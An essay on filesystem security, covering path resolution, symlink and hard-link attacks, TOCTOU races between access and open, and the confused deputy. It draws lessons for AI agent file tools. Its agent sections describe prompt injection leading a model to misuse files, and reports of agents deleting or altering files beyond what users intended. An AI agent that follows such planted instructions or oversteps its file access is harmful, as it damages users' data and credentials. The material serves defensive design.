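# What decades of filesystem vulnerability research teach about agent tool interfaces

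## How a path name becomes a file, and how an agent's tools use path names

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. Much of that work involves files. Agents read source code, write documents, move folders and delete data that looks temporary. The model identifies a file by writing a path name, such as `/home/ann/notes.txt`, and an ordinary program passes that text to the operating system. Unix programs have used path names this way since the 1970s, and path names have caused security flaws for about as long.

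The flaws arise because a path name is separate from the file it leads to. The file a name leads to can change from one moment to the next. Several names can lead to the same file, and a name that seems to be inside a directory can lead outside it. Programmers have met these problems in privileged Unix utilities, archive unpackers, version control and container software, and their fixes have varied widely in quality. Designers of agent tools now have to choose among the same fixes.

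### Walking through one path name

The kernel, the core of the operating system, turns a path name into a file by looking up its components, the parts separated by slashes, one at a time. This is called path resolution, and the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* sets out its rules. If the path name begins with a slash, resolution starts at the root directory, the top of the file tree. Otherwise it starts at the current working directory of the process (the running program), so `notes.txt` can refer to different files in different processes.

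During the walk, the kernel keeps track of a current lookup directory. It looks up the next component there and, if it finds a directory, moves into it. If it finds a symbolic link, which is a file that holds another path name, it resolves that path name first and continues from the result. The component `..` means the parent of the current lookup directory.

Suppose Ann keeps a project in `/home/ann/project`, and the project contains a symbolic link named `shared` that holds the path name `/srv/team/docs`. A program opens `/home/ann/project/shared/../notes.txt`.

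| Component | What the kernel finds | Where the walk then stands |
|---|---|---|
| leading `/` | an absolute path name | `/` |
| `home` | a directory | `/home` |
| `ann` | a directory | `/home/ann` |
| `project` | a directory | `/home/ann/project` |
| `shared` | a symbolic link, which the kernel resolves from the root | `/srv/team/docs` |
| `..` | the parent of `docs` | `/srv/team` |
| `notes.txt` | a file | `/srv/team/notes.txt` |

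Python's `os.path.normpath` gives a different answer because it edits the text of the path without looking at the disk. It assumes that going into `shared` and up again cancels out, so it removes both components and returns `/home/ann/project/notes.txt`. That is a different file, which may not exist. It is also inside Ann's project, while the file that the kernel opens is outside. A program that permits only files in the project could therefore check the shortened path, approve it, and then open a forbidden file by using the original path. Shortening a path this way is safe only if no component before a `..` is a symbolic link, and a program can't determine that from the text alone.

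Most Unix shells, the programs that interpret typed commands, keep their own textual record of the directory the user has entered. After `cd shared`, the command `cd ..` therefore returns to `/home/ann/project`, while `ls ..` lists the contents of `/srv/team`.

The last component of a path name need not exist, since the program may be about to create it. If it is a symbolic link, the result depends on the operation: the system call `stat` reports on the file behind the link, `lstat` reports on the link itself, and deletion removes the link but not its target. Links can lead to further links, and Linux returns an error if one path name requires following more than 40 of them. The kernel also checks that the process has search permission for every directory it passes through. The superuser, the administrator's account on a Unix system, bypasses such checks.

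Canonicalization means rewriting a path name to one standard form so that a program can compare it with another. To do this reliably, a program has to consult the file system. The C function `realpath()` follows every link in the path, as the kernel does, and returns `/srv/team/notes.txt` for Ann's example. The result is correct at the time of the walk but may become wrong if the file system changes afterward. If the file does not exist yet, `realpath()` returns an error, and the programmer has to canonicalize the parent directory and append the last component by hand, which can introduce mistakes.

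### Inodes, hard links and descriptors

A directory is essentially a table that pairs names with inodes. An inode records a file's owner, its permissions and where its data is on the disk, but not its name. Two directory entries can therefore point to the same inode. Each entry is a hard link, and neither is the original. If `/home/ann/project/draft.txt` and `/home/ann/private/plan.txt` share an inode, whatever a program writes through one name appears under the other.

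Unlike symbolic links, hard links cannot cross from one file system to another, and modern systems mostly forbid them for directories. But they are harder to detect by checking path names, because there is nothing to resolve. `realpath()` returns `/home/ann/project/draft.txt` unchanged because that path is already canonical, and the result doesn't show that the file has a second name outside the project.

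Any process with write permission on a directory can rename, remove or replace the entries in it. Ordinary programs do this constantly. For example, many text editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, so the name refers to a new inode after every save.

When a program opens a file, the kernel resolves the path name once and returns a file descriptor, a small number the program then uses in place of the path name. Every read and write through that descriptor goes to the same inode, even if another process has since renamed the file or put a different one in its place. If someone deletes the name, the inode survives until the last descriptor for it closes. The descriptor only determines which file the program uses, so other programs can still change the file's contents while it is open.

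The order of operations in a program therefore matters. If a program examines a path name and then opens the same path name, the kernel walks the path twice, and the two walks may end at different inodes. Opening the file first and examining it through the descriptor avoids this, because the program examines the same file it is going to use. Linux can also start a walk from a descriptor for a trusted directory and refuse any path that leaves that directory, which container software came to rely on.

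### Link following, races and path traversal

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Most path name flaws fall under one of three entries.

MITRE's *CWE-59* defines link following as accessing a file by its name without properly preventing that name from being a link to something unintended. The entry covers symbolic links, hard links and Windows shortcuts. In one recorded example, a program checked for symbolic links but still let an attacker overwrite a file through a hard link. According to MITRE, an attack usually also needs loose permissions on a directory, a file name that the attacker can predict, or a race condition.

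MITRE's *CWE-367* covers this race under the name "time-of-check to time-of-use", or TOCTOU. A program checks something and then acts on the result, but the thing changes in between. The standard example in the entry is a privileged program that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens it. Both calls take a file name rather than a handle, so nothing guarantees that they reach the same file. The most basic advice is to leave out the check, which, according to the entry, doesn't fix the problem and only removes a false sense of security. MITRE also warns against equating races with links. A program that blindly follows a symbolic link that has sat in a code repository for a year is still at fault, even though no race is involved.

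Path traversal (CWE-22) means using a path name to reach a file outside a permitted directory. MITRE's entry distinguishes a relative form, which climbs out with `..`, from an absolute form, which names a file elsewhere. In one of its examples, a program deletes a file if the path name begins with `/safe_dir/`. The path name `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes this check but leads outside the directory. The program should have canonicalized the path name, or converted it to standard form, before checking it. Stripping out `../` sequences is a poor substitute, because the remaining characters can join to form a new one. MITRE recommends calling a built-in function such as `realpath()` before the comparison.

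That repair can still leave a race. `realpath()` returns text, so a program that approves this text and then opens it walks the path a second time. Even a tool that avoids the mistake in the `/safe_dir/` example can be vulnerable to anyone able to replace a directory with a link between the two walks.

Path traversal remains one of the most serious software weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it sixth, down from fifth the year before, and counts ten path traversal flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The American cybersecurity agency CISA announced the ranking on December 11, 2025, in a notice of the same title, and it was still the latest in late November 2026. Link following and TOCTOU races are not in the top 25. The CWE entry for path traversal, CWE-22, lists AI and machine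 learning as the only technology in which the weakness is "often prevalent".

### The confused deputy

A program can resolve a path name correctly, with no link or race involved, and still write to the wrong file. The classic account is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare had installed a compiler in a system directory, and a customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

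The compiler also recorded each customer's use in a billing file. As UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain, the compiler had permission to write to this file, but ordinary users did not. A user gave the file's name as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

The compiler was a deputy, a program acting for somebody else with more authority than that person had. It used the user's authority for the user's own directory and the system's authority for the billing file, but when it opened a file it could not state which of the two it was relying on. GNU's *confused deputy*, a short note from the free software project, explains that this problem can arise whenever designation and authorization are separated. A path name only designates a file, and the right to access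 the file comes from whichever process uses the name.

A file descriptor both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. If the user had opened the debugging file and passed the compiler a descriptor, the operating system would have checked the user's own permissions when the file was opened, and the trick would have failed. References of this kind are called capabilities, and the Tymshare episode convinced Hardy that they were necessary.

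### An agent's file tools

The model in an agent accesses files only through a program called the harness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes the arrangement that current products share. The user starts the agent in a project directory and gives it a task. The model emits a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the call on the user's machine and returns the result to the model as text, and the model emits the next call. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

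File tools come in two forms. Built-in tools perform fixed operations such as reading, writing, editing and searching. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they have names like Read, Write and Grep. They take the path name as a separate argument, so the harness can inspect it before acting. Most harnesses restrict access to files outside the project more than to files inside it. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot deny access to outside files, Claude Code and OpenCode ask the user, Codex CLI asks before reading and refuses to write, and Cursor allows both. To apply any of these rules except Cursor's, the harness must work out whether a path name leads outside the project, which Ann's `shared` link makes difficult.

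The shell tool takes a whole command as text and passes it to a shell, which can run any program the user has. The shell first expands `~` to the user's home directory and `*` to a list of matching names. The programs it starts can then open any file the user can. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a project written in Rust. If one of the project's dependencies is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and change the shell's configuration. The command itself contains no path name. The harness's rules for built-in tools do not cover any of this, so harnesses rely instead on filters that match the command's text against patterns, or on a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a process can reach, whatever commands it runs.

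The path names in a session come from several sources. Ann may type one into her request. More often the model composes one, from a directory listing it has just received or from a guess about where such files usually are. It may also copy one from other text it has read, such as an error message, a README file or a web page. If the path includes a symbolic link, whoever made the link chose part of the path the kernel follows, and in a downloaded repository that person can be a stranger.

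The agent runs with Ann's privileges, so when it uses any of these names, the kernel checks the file's permissions against her account. The agent can therefore read Ann's SSH key and delete her photographs, because she is allowed to do both. The kernel has no record of who chose the name. Ordinary Unix permissions also can't represent a project directory or a task, so unless a sandbox is active, the boundary of a project or task exists only in the harness.

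The Tymshare compiler held the system's authority and took a file name from a customer. The harness is in a similar position, since it holds Ann's authority and takes file names from a model. The model adds a step, because it may have taken those names from a text by someone Ann has never met.

That last step can be deliberate. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took up the comparison with Hardy's compiler in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating the attack as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection slips commands into the data that a website sends to its database, and programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. A language model offers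 no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that the model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. The Record, a security news site, reports that the agency believes the traditional remedies for confused deputies do not apply to language models and that some risk will always remain.

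This pessimism is about the model, where it seems well founded. The harness, however, is a conventional program that receives a path name and opens a file, so the traditional remedies are available for that step. They can limit which files a misled model can reach, but they don't protect the files it is supposed to reach.

### Accident and manipulation

An agent can damage the wrong file without any attacker if the model uses the wrong current directory, does more than the user asked, or deletes a folder that is actually a link to something valuable. In a manipulation, an attacker causes the damage by planting a link, choosing a file name, or writing instructions for the model to read.

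Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 130 of them, one cause was that the model took an action the user had not intended. Prompt injection was a cause in 21. These counts are better evidence of what users encounter and complain about than of risk, because users often don't notice a stolen credential as they would a deleted directory. The cases that victims never discovered reached the collection through security researchers.

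Defending against manipulation also means fixing flaws that rarely cause accidents. A check that fails only if another process renames a file within the same millisecond will hardly ever fail by chance, so a programmer worried only about accidents might reasonably leave it unfixed. But an attacker can retry until the timing works. Agents also make accidental failures more likely, because many seconds can pass between the tool call that reads a file and the one that writes it, often while the file's owner is working in the same directory.

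## Checking access before opening a file: the race of 1979 and the attempts to close it

The idea of a TOCTOU race is older than the Unix system call that became its standard example. McPhee (1974), in *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2*, catalogued integrity problems in an IBM mainframe operating system. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues quote his definition in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*: a flaw exists if time passes between a validity check and the operation connected with it, and another program can use that time to change what was checked. In 1979 Unix acquired a system call that invited this mistake, and researchers were still proposing and breaking repairs for it thirty years later.

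### A permission check for setuid programs

A Unix program normally runs with the privileges of the user who starts it, but a setuid program runs with those of the program file's owner, often the superuser. The kernel keeps two user IDs for such a process. The real user ID identifies the person who started it, and the effective user ID determines what the process may do.

*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the difficulty with a printing program that needs the superuser's authority to write to the print queue. If Ann gives the program the path name of a file, it should print the file only if she could read it herself. But when the program opens the file, the kernel checks the program's effective user ID, which is the superuser's, and would allow it to open any file, so the program is a confused deputy like the Tymshare compiler.

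Version 7 Unix added the system call `access` in 1979 to deal with this. The call takes a path name and reports whether the real user could read, write or execute the file. The entry in the UNIX Programmer’s Manual, *access(2)*, describes it as "useful to set-UID programs" and gives no warning. Dean and Hu (2004), in the original *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, whose title Borisov and colleagues borrowed for their reply, reconstruct the intended use as a short fragment of C, in essence:

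```c
if (access(path, R_OK) == 0)
    fd = open(path, O_RDONLY);
```

Each call is atomic in the sense that the program makes it as one step and gets one answer, but the pair together is not atomic. The kernel may let other processes run after `access` returns and before `open` begins, and on a machine with several processors they run in parallel anyway. The two calls share only the text in `path`. `access` returns yes or no without a reference to the file it examined, so `open` walks the path name again.

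*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a case in which a user names their own file, `/tmp/X`, and `access` approves it. Before the program calls `open`, the user replaces the file with a hard link to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts. The program then opens `/etc/passwd` for writing with superuser privileges. Both calls work correctly, and a test for symbolic links would not detect the hard link.

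### The xterm advisory

Nobody seems to know who first noticed this race. Dean and Hu looked for a published description from before 1993 and found none. However, several Unix veterans, including Dennis Ritchie and Brian Kernighan, agreed that the problem was part of programmers' folklore by the late 1980s. Bishop's own 1987 guide to writing setuid programs does not mention it.

The first formal report that Tsafrir and colleagues know of came in 1993 from CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws. It concerned xterm, a terminal window program that could save a session to a log file. Many systems installed it as setuid. According to DOVES (1998), a database of vulnerabilities at the University of California, Davis, xterm used `access` to check that the real user could write to the log file and then called `open`. The log was usually in the user's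 home directory, where the user could replace any file. CERT warned that anyone with an account could create files or modify any existing file, and so gain the superuser's powers.

The public patch disabled logging, but CERT added that a variation of the flaw remained for anyone who turned it back on. Suarez (1995) noted in *safe logging xterm*, posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq, that the next release of the window system, X11R6, also shipped with logging off. Suarez's group at Columbia University had kept the feature by changing xterm to drop superuser privileges at startup and regain them only when necessary.

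Programmers on the same list had already considered a simpler repair: opening the file first, checking access afterward and closing the file if the user had no right to it. der Mouse (1994), in a thread titled *access(2)--a security hole?*, explained why this fails. If the program may create missing files, it can create one where the user could not, and it cannot always tell afterward whether the file already existed. The later check also takes a path name, and by then the user may have switched the name back. In der Mouse's view, the only correct method was to perform the operation under the ID of the user who must be able to perform it.

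Replacing the second check with `fstat`, which reports on an open file through its descriptor, doesn't solve the problem either. `fstat` reliably returns the file's owner, type and permission bits, but Ann's right to read the file also depends on whether she may search every directory on its path. Tsafrir and colleagues give the example of a file `x/y` where only the owner of `x` can enter that directory. The permission bits from `fstat` may allow everyone to read `y`, even though only that owner can reach it.

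### Which pairs of calls are dangerous

Bishop and Dilger turned informal knowledge of these races into rules that a program could apply. They compare a path name to an indirect pointer, because it leads to a file through directories that may change, and a file descriptor to a direct pointer. They use the term "binding flaws" for the errors that arise when a program assumes that a name stays bound to one object.

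An exploitable binding flaw requires two conditions. One is the programming condition, in which a program makes two calls about the same file and the second call depends on the result of the first. The calls are dangerous if both use the path name, or if the first uses the path name and the second uses a descriptor that the first did not produce. They are safe if both use the same descriptor.

The environmental condition concerns the machine on which the code runs. Somebody untrustworthy must be able to change what the name leads to in the interval between the calls. Write *w(d)* for the statement that an untrusted user can change the binding of component *d* in that interval. For a path name `/d1/d2/f`, Bishop and Dilger prove that

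*w*(/d1/d2/f) = *w*(d1) or *w*(d2) or *w*(f).

One loosely protected directory near the top of the path therefore cancels out strict permissions below it. If the path includes a symbolic link, every component of the link's target must be trustworthy too. If the program reads the file, the file's contents must also be trustworthy, since an attacker could rewrite the file without changing its name.

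This test checks which user accounts can write to a directory. It would usually report no danger in an agent's project directory, because Ann's editor, her build tools and the install scripts of packages she has downloaded all run under her account.

To test the programming condition, Bishop and Dilger wrote a script that searched C source code for risky pairs of calls with the same path name argument. They ran it on version 8.6.10 of the mail server sendmail. The script reported 24 pairs, and inspection showed that 5 were real flaws. One of these let a user change the permissions of other people's files. The next version of sendmail fixed it by using `fchmod`, which changes permissions through a file descriptor, on every system that had the call.

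The many false reports came partly from the script's crude matching, but a perfect version is impossible. Bishop and Dilger show that whether a program contains an exploitable flaw of this kind is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. Even so, Borisov and colleagues cite a later, imperfect tool that found 41 file system races in Red Hat Linux 9.

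### A proof that more checks cannot help

A programmer who finds such a pair may be tempted to add checks. After opening the file, the program could call `access` again, open the name a second time and compare inode numbers to see whether anything had moved. Programmers widely believed that no arrangement of this kind could work, but according to Dean and Hu nobody had stated the claim precisely or proved it. They showed that a setuid program cannot be secure against the race between `access` and `open` under three assumptions:

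1. The program can find out whether the real user may have a file only by means of the path name, and not from a descriptor.
2. No call that checks permission also returns, in the same step, a descriptor or other unchangeable identifier for the file.
3. The attacker can win every race against the program.

For the proof, write down the program's system calls in order as a string of letters, with *a* for every access check and *o* for every other call, such as `open` or `fstat`. The attacker has two moves. Move *g* makes the path name lead to a good file, one that the user may read, and move *b* makes it lead to a bad file, one that the user may not. Suppose the program makes its calls in the order

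*a o a o o*.

The attacker plays *g* immediately before each check and *b* immediately after it, which produces the combined sequence

*g a b o g a b o o*.

Every check now reaches the good file and grants permission. The remaining calls all reach the same bad file, so comparing inode numbers reveals no discrepancy. The method works for any string. If the program contains *n* checks, the attacker plays the pair *g b* *n* times. Adding a check means the attacker must make one more swap, but it gives the program no new information. If the program chooses among several sequences of calls, the attacker can treat each sequence separately. The attacker also doesn't need perfect timing, because the program can be run repeatedly and one success is enough.

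Dean and Hu point out that the result extends beyond file permissions to any situation in which a program cannot check a resource and acquire it in one step. That includes the race that remains when a harness uses `realpath()` to check that a path is inside the project and then opens it.

### Requiring the attacker to win many races

Dean and Hu wanted a solution that ran on every Unix system without kernel changes, so they kept the first two assumptions and challenged the third. A real attacker wins a given race only some of the time. They reasoned that if the program could force the attacker to win many races in a row, the chance of winning them all might become negligible, much as a long key makes a cipher impractical to guess.

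Their defense begins with the usual `access` and `open`, then adds *k* strengthening rounds. In each round the program calls `access` again, opens the path name again and checks that it reached the same file as before. The calls must be harmless to repeat, which rules out creating a file or opening a tape drive that rewinds.

In the notation of the proof, the program now performs *a o* a total of *k* + 1 times. With one strengthening round the string is *a o a o*. The attacker needs the good file in place for each *a* and the same bad file for each *o*, so the name has to change in all three gaps between the letters. In general the string has 2*k* + 2 letters and 2*k* + 1 gaps, and the attacker must win at least one race in each gap. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability *p*, the chance of winning them all is about

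*p*^(2*k* + 1).

The work for the program grows in proportion to *k*, while the attacker's chances shrink exponentially, provided that *p* is small. The formula gives these chances of success for a single attempt:

| Chance of winning one race | *k* = 1 (3 races) | *k* = 7 (15 races) | *k* = 100 (201 races) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10^−9 | 10^−45 | 10^−603 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10^−15 | 10^−201 |
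| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 6 × 10^−10 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

An attacker who wins one race in ten has almost no chance of getting through seven rounds, but one who wins 99 in a hundred gets through seven rounds on most attempts and a hundred rounds on about one attempt in eight.

Dean and Hu measured *p* by attacking the pair of calls with no strengthening rounds. On single-processor machines, their first attempts never succeeded, and they needed careful tuning to win the race a few times.

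| Machine | Processors | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MHz Pentium III, Linux | 1 | 1,500,000 | 1 |
| 500 MHz Pentium III, FreeBSD | 1 | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| 40 MHz Sun SPARCstation 2, SunOS | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,316 |
| 300 MHz Sun Ultra-60, Solaris | 2 | 1,000,000 | 117,573 |

They tested the SPARCstation, from the early 1990s, to check an explanation for the low numbers. A single processor runs one process for a slice of time, typically tens of milliseconds, before switching to another. Slices had hardly changed in length in decades, but processors had become far faster, so a modern machine would usually finish both calls within one slice. As expected, attacks succeeded much more often on the old machine. On the two-processor Sun, the attacker's program could run at the same time as its victim, and nearly 12 percent of the attacks succeeded. That result is more relevant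 to later computers than the other three, since machines with several processors became the norm.

Dean and Hu never saw an attack succeed against even one strengthening round. This was weak evidence, since they also had trouble tuning the attack for that case. They therefore made the races artificially easy to win by inserting pauses into the program. With pauses of random length, the attack succeeded 99,992 times in 100,000 attempts on Linux with no strengthening, 43,479 times with one round, 16,479 with two, and 550 with five. Each added round cut the number of successes to about 30 to 43 percent of what it had been, and FreeBSD gave almost the same figures. These results matched the exponential decline predicted by the theory, at least for this attack.

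In an earlier version of the same experiment, the pauses had a fixed length, so the attacker could synchronize with the program and succeeded nearly every time, even with moderately many rounds. Dean and Hu identified synchronization as the greatest threat to the scheme and recommended random delays to prevent it. For ordinary programs, they estimated *p* at between one in a million and one in ten and recommended *k* = 7, which puts the attacker's chance of success below 10^−15.

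They also considered a stronger claim, that a superuser program might be perfectly safe after one round on one version of Linux with a single processor. They urged readers not to rely on this, because it depended on undocumented kernel behavior and on nobody moving the program to a machine with more than one processor.

### Two defenses and two defeats

A year later Borisov and colleagues disproved the assumption that each race is hard to win. With the recommended seven rounds, their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and 100 of 100 on Solaris. If the races are independent, winning fifteen in a row 92 percent of the time requires a chance of about 0.994 in each. Even with a thousand rounds, the attack succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux. Borisov and colleagues then devised a stronger version of the defense, in which the program chose randomly between `access`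 and `open` at each step. They broke that version too, with a success rate of 19 to 88 percent against a hundred rounds, depending on the system.

Hu acknowledged on his own list of publications that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished", and added that the theory was still valid but relied on an attacker who sometimes loses. The comparison with cryptography failed because an attacker can affect the length of a race but can't make the bits of a randomly chosen key easier to guess. The user whose access the program is checking also supplies the path name that the kernel has to resolve, and can use it to influence the race. Dean and Hu's trials had measured *p* for one attack, and a better attack had a different *p*.

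Tsafrir and colleagues responded in 2008 with a program that stops an attacker from controlling the time between one check and the next. It splits the path name and applies the repeated checks to one component at a time, so it never passes the kernel a long path chosen by the user. If a component is a symbolic link, the program reads the link and processes its target the same way.

Tsafrir and colleagues tested this under conditions that deliberately favored the attacker. The defending program recorded each step in shared memory just before taking it, so the attacking program always knew exactly how far it had got. On five multiprocessor machines, the attacker won at most about 6 percent of the rounds. They estimated the expected time to a successful attack by dividing the duration of one round by *p*^*k*. With files on a local disk, the estimate for the most vulnerable machine was a little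 over a month with *k* = 7, about two and a half years with *k* = 8 and 53 years with *k* = 9. Over a network file system, the lowest estimate for *k* = 9 was under ten months, on a machine that had been the safest of the five with a local disk.

Tsafrir and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments were not proof. Their argument assumed that attackers could not systematically slow the new procedure down. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) defeated the procedure the following year in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*. Their attack worked on several Unix systems, on both single-processor and multiprocessor machines.

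The same attack also broke a kernel defense that Tsyrklevich and Yee built in 2003. Their modified kernel detected likely pairs of check and use, and suspended any process that interfered between them. Cai and colleagues argue that such a detector protects a program imperfectly unless it has a model of that program, since the kernel receives separate calls and must infer which of them belong together. They advise programmers to use provably secure methods.

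Both user-level defenses failed in a similar way. Their designers based the safety margin on the best attack they could build or imagine, and somebody else then built a better one. A developer who runs a million race attempts against an agent's file tool and sees no failures has the same kind of evidence that Dean and Hu had in 2004.

### Repairs that satisfy the theorem

The methods that lasted do not depend on how skilled the attacker is. They make one of the theorem's first two assumptions false, so winning every race no longer helps the attacker.

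Dean and Hu suggested combining the check and the open in a single call. A new option for `open`, named `O_RUID`, would make the kernel use the real user ID for its permission check. The kernel would resolve the path name once, check whether Ann may open the file it found, and return a descriptor for that same file. An attacker could still change what the name refers to before or after the call, but could not make the kernel check one file and open another. Linux's later `openat2` applies the same principle to checking whether a path stays inside a given directory.

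Existing systems already let a program open a file with the requester's own authority, as der Mouse recommended. The program temporarily sets its effective user ID to the real one, calls `open`, and then restores its privileges. The kernel checks permissions during the open, so the program doesn't need a separate check. Ubuntu's copy of the current Linux manual page for `access` recommends this as a safer alternative and warns that checking with `access` before opening "creates a security hole". Arch Linux's copy keeps the warning and lists `access` in the 2024 edition of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, so the call is still standard decades after its original use was found to be unsafe.

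Dean and Hu had avoided this repair because the calls for changing user IDs behave differently from one Unix system to another and sometimes fail silently. A program can avoid part of the trouble by starting a child process that permanently gives up its privileges, opens the file and passes the descriptor back. Borisov and colleagues implemented this method and ran it on Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris. On Linux it took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls, 30 for the seven strengthening rounds that Dean and Hu had recommended, and 393 for a hundred rounds, which still didn't work. Tsafrir and colleagues object that code for passing descriptors is not fully portable either, which makes it harder to write but doesn't affect its security.

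An agent's harness already runs under Ann's account, so switching user IDs would change nothing unless someone first gave the agent its own account. A sandbox can restrict the agent in a similar way, because the kernel then enforces the limit as it opens the file.

The remaining repair is to base the access decision on file descriptors. Mazières and Kaashoek proposed a general design of this kind in *Secure Applications Need Flexible Operating Systems* (1997). They attributed many Unix security holes to the fact that file names are separate from the files they denote, and to the fact that the kernel considers all of a process's privileges when deciding whether to allow a call. In their design, system calls would act on file objects instead of path names, and programs would control whether the search for a file follows symbolic links. A program would also specify whose authority to use for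 each call, and the kernel would check access during that call.

Mazières and Kaashoek's example is ssh, a program for logging in to other machines. It needed the superuser's authority to read one protected file, but it also had to write files in an ordinary user's home directory without overwriting anything the user could not overwrite. Its author ended up splitting it into three processes that communicated through pipes. They argue that writing a file on the user's behalf would have been trivial if ssh could have named the authority to use for each call. The same feature would have protected Tymshare's billing file. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. Eleven years later, Tsafrir and colleagues still did not expect ordinary systems to offer programmers such an interface.

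Bishop made a narrower proposal, a version of `access` that takes a descriptor, but it runs into the difficulty with `x/y`. The same inode may have one name in a directory that Ann can enter and another in a directory that she cannot. Tsafrir and colleagues point out that a descriptor for the file alone is not enough to determine which name applies.

The program can supply the missing information by keeping track of the route. Tsafrir and colleagues outlined a procedure that opens the path one directory at a time, reads each directory's owner and permission bits through its descriptor, and looks up the next component in that directory. Because the program already holds open each directory it checks, an attacker cannot substitute a different one by renaming it. Tsafrir and colleagues considered the code tedious but straightforward to write, and with it their own defense would no longer have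 depended on chance.

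## Symbolic links in shared temporary directories

The race between `access` and `open` concerns a file that already exists. Programs have a similar problem when they create one, most often in `/tmp`, where Unix programs keep files they need only briefly. The directory is world-writable, so any user can create files in it. A flag set on the directory, called the sticky bit, stops users from deleting or renaming one another's files, but it doesn't reserve names, so anyone can take a name before the program that was going to use it.

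Suppose a backup program runs as the superuser and always writes its log to `/tmp/backup.log`. Another user, Bob, creates a symbolic link at that path pointing to `/etc/passwd`. The next time the program opens its log, the kernel follows the link and the program overwrites the list of accounts. Bob doesn't have to win a race, because he can create the link days in advance.

Many programs instead pick a new name each time. The older C function `mktemp` uses `lstat` to find an unused name and returns it as text for the program to open. Cowan, Beattie and colleagues explain in *RaceGuard* that this brings the race back, because an attacker who guesses the name can create a link there between the check and the open. If the link points to a file that doesn't exist, the program may create it. That file could be `/etc/nologin`, whose presence keeps ordinary users from logging in.

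### Exclusive creation

With the flag `O_CREAT`, `open` creates a missing file but also accepts an existing one. Adding `O_EXCL` makes the call fail if the name exists at all, and a symbolic link counts as existing even if it leads nowhere. The function `mkstemp` chooses a name, creates the file with both flags and returns a descriptor for it:

```c
/* unsafe: looks for a free name, then opens it */
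name = mktemp(template);
fd = open(name, O_CREAT | O_RDWR, 0600);

/* safe: creates the file or fails, in one step */
fd = mkstemp(template);
```

The kernel tests the name and creates the file in a single operation, so an attacker can't act between the two steps. Bob can still take a name first and make the call fail, but he can't redirect the program to another file.

Reports of the flaw kept arriving even though this repair was well known. Tsafrir and colleagues found 450 entries for "symlink attack" in the US National Vulnerability Database on September 5, 2007, including 73 from 2001 and 106 from 2005. The affected programs included Firefox, OpenSSL, Perl and gzip. They also cite a study by Wei and Pu, which found 20 advisories about TOCTOU races among those CERT published from 2000 to 2004. Eleven of those flaws gave an attacker superuser privileges. These figures count reported flaws,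 not attacks. Cowan and colleagues noted that ready-made exploits for races were extremely rare compared with those for other common flaws, and guessed that casual attackers found races too much trouble.

### Teaching programmers the safe call

The Linux manual told programmers never to use `mktemp`, but according to Cowan and colleagues the Apache web server still used it in 2001, partly because the safe calls were not available on every system.

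Programmers can also undo the protection even when they use the right tool. Grohne (2014), in *Getting tempfile/mktemp wrong*, found shell scripts that called a safe command to create a temporary file and then added a suffix to the name it returned. The command had created `/tmp/fileX`, but the script wrote to `/tmp/fileX.suffix`, which it had not created. The command has an option for adding a suffix safely. Libraries that create temporary files have flaws too. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-54798* describes one in `tmp`, a Node.js package that could create files outside the intended directory because it did not properly check a symbolic link. Red Hat rated the flaw low severity because an attacker needs local access and a specific setup.

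### RaceGuard

Cowan and colleagues tried to protect programs whose developers had not fixed them. RaceGuard, their 2001 change to the Linux kernel, records the file names that a process looks for and doesn't find. If the process then tries to create one of those files and the name now exists, the kernel treats this as interference and stops the process. For recorded names, it also resolves the path twice, once following links and once not, to catch links whose targets don't exist.

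RaceGuard stores only seven file names per process, on the assumption that programs create a file soon after looking for it. Early versions raised false alarms when the version control program CVS looked for `foo`, moved to another directory and created `foo` there. Storing full path names fixed this. The finished version increased the time to compile the Linux kernel by 0.4 percent.

To test RaceGuard, Cowan and colleagues altered `mktemp` to reveal its chosen file name and pause for 30 seconds. They then attacked four real programs. On an ordinary kernel, all four overwrote the wrong file, and RaceGuard stopped the same attacks. However, RaceGuard was built to stop this kind of attack, and Cai and colleagues later bypassed a more general kernel detector.

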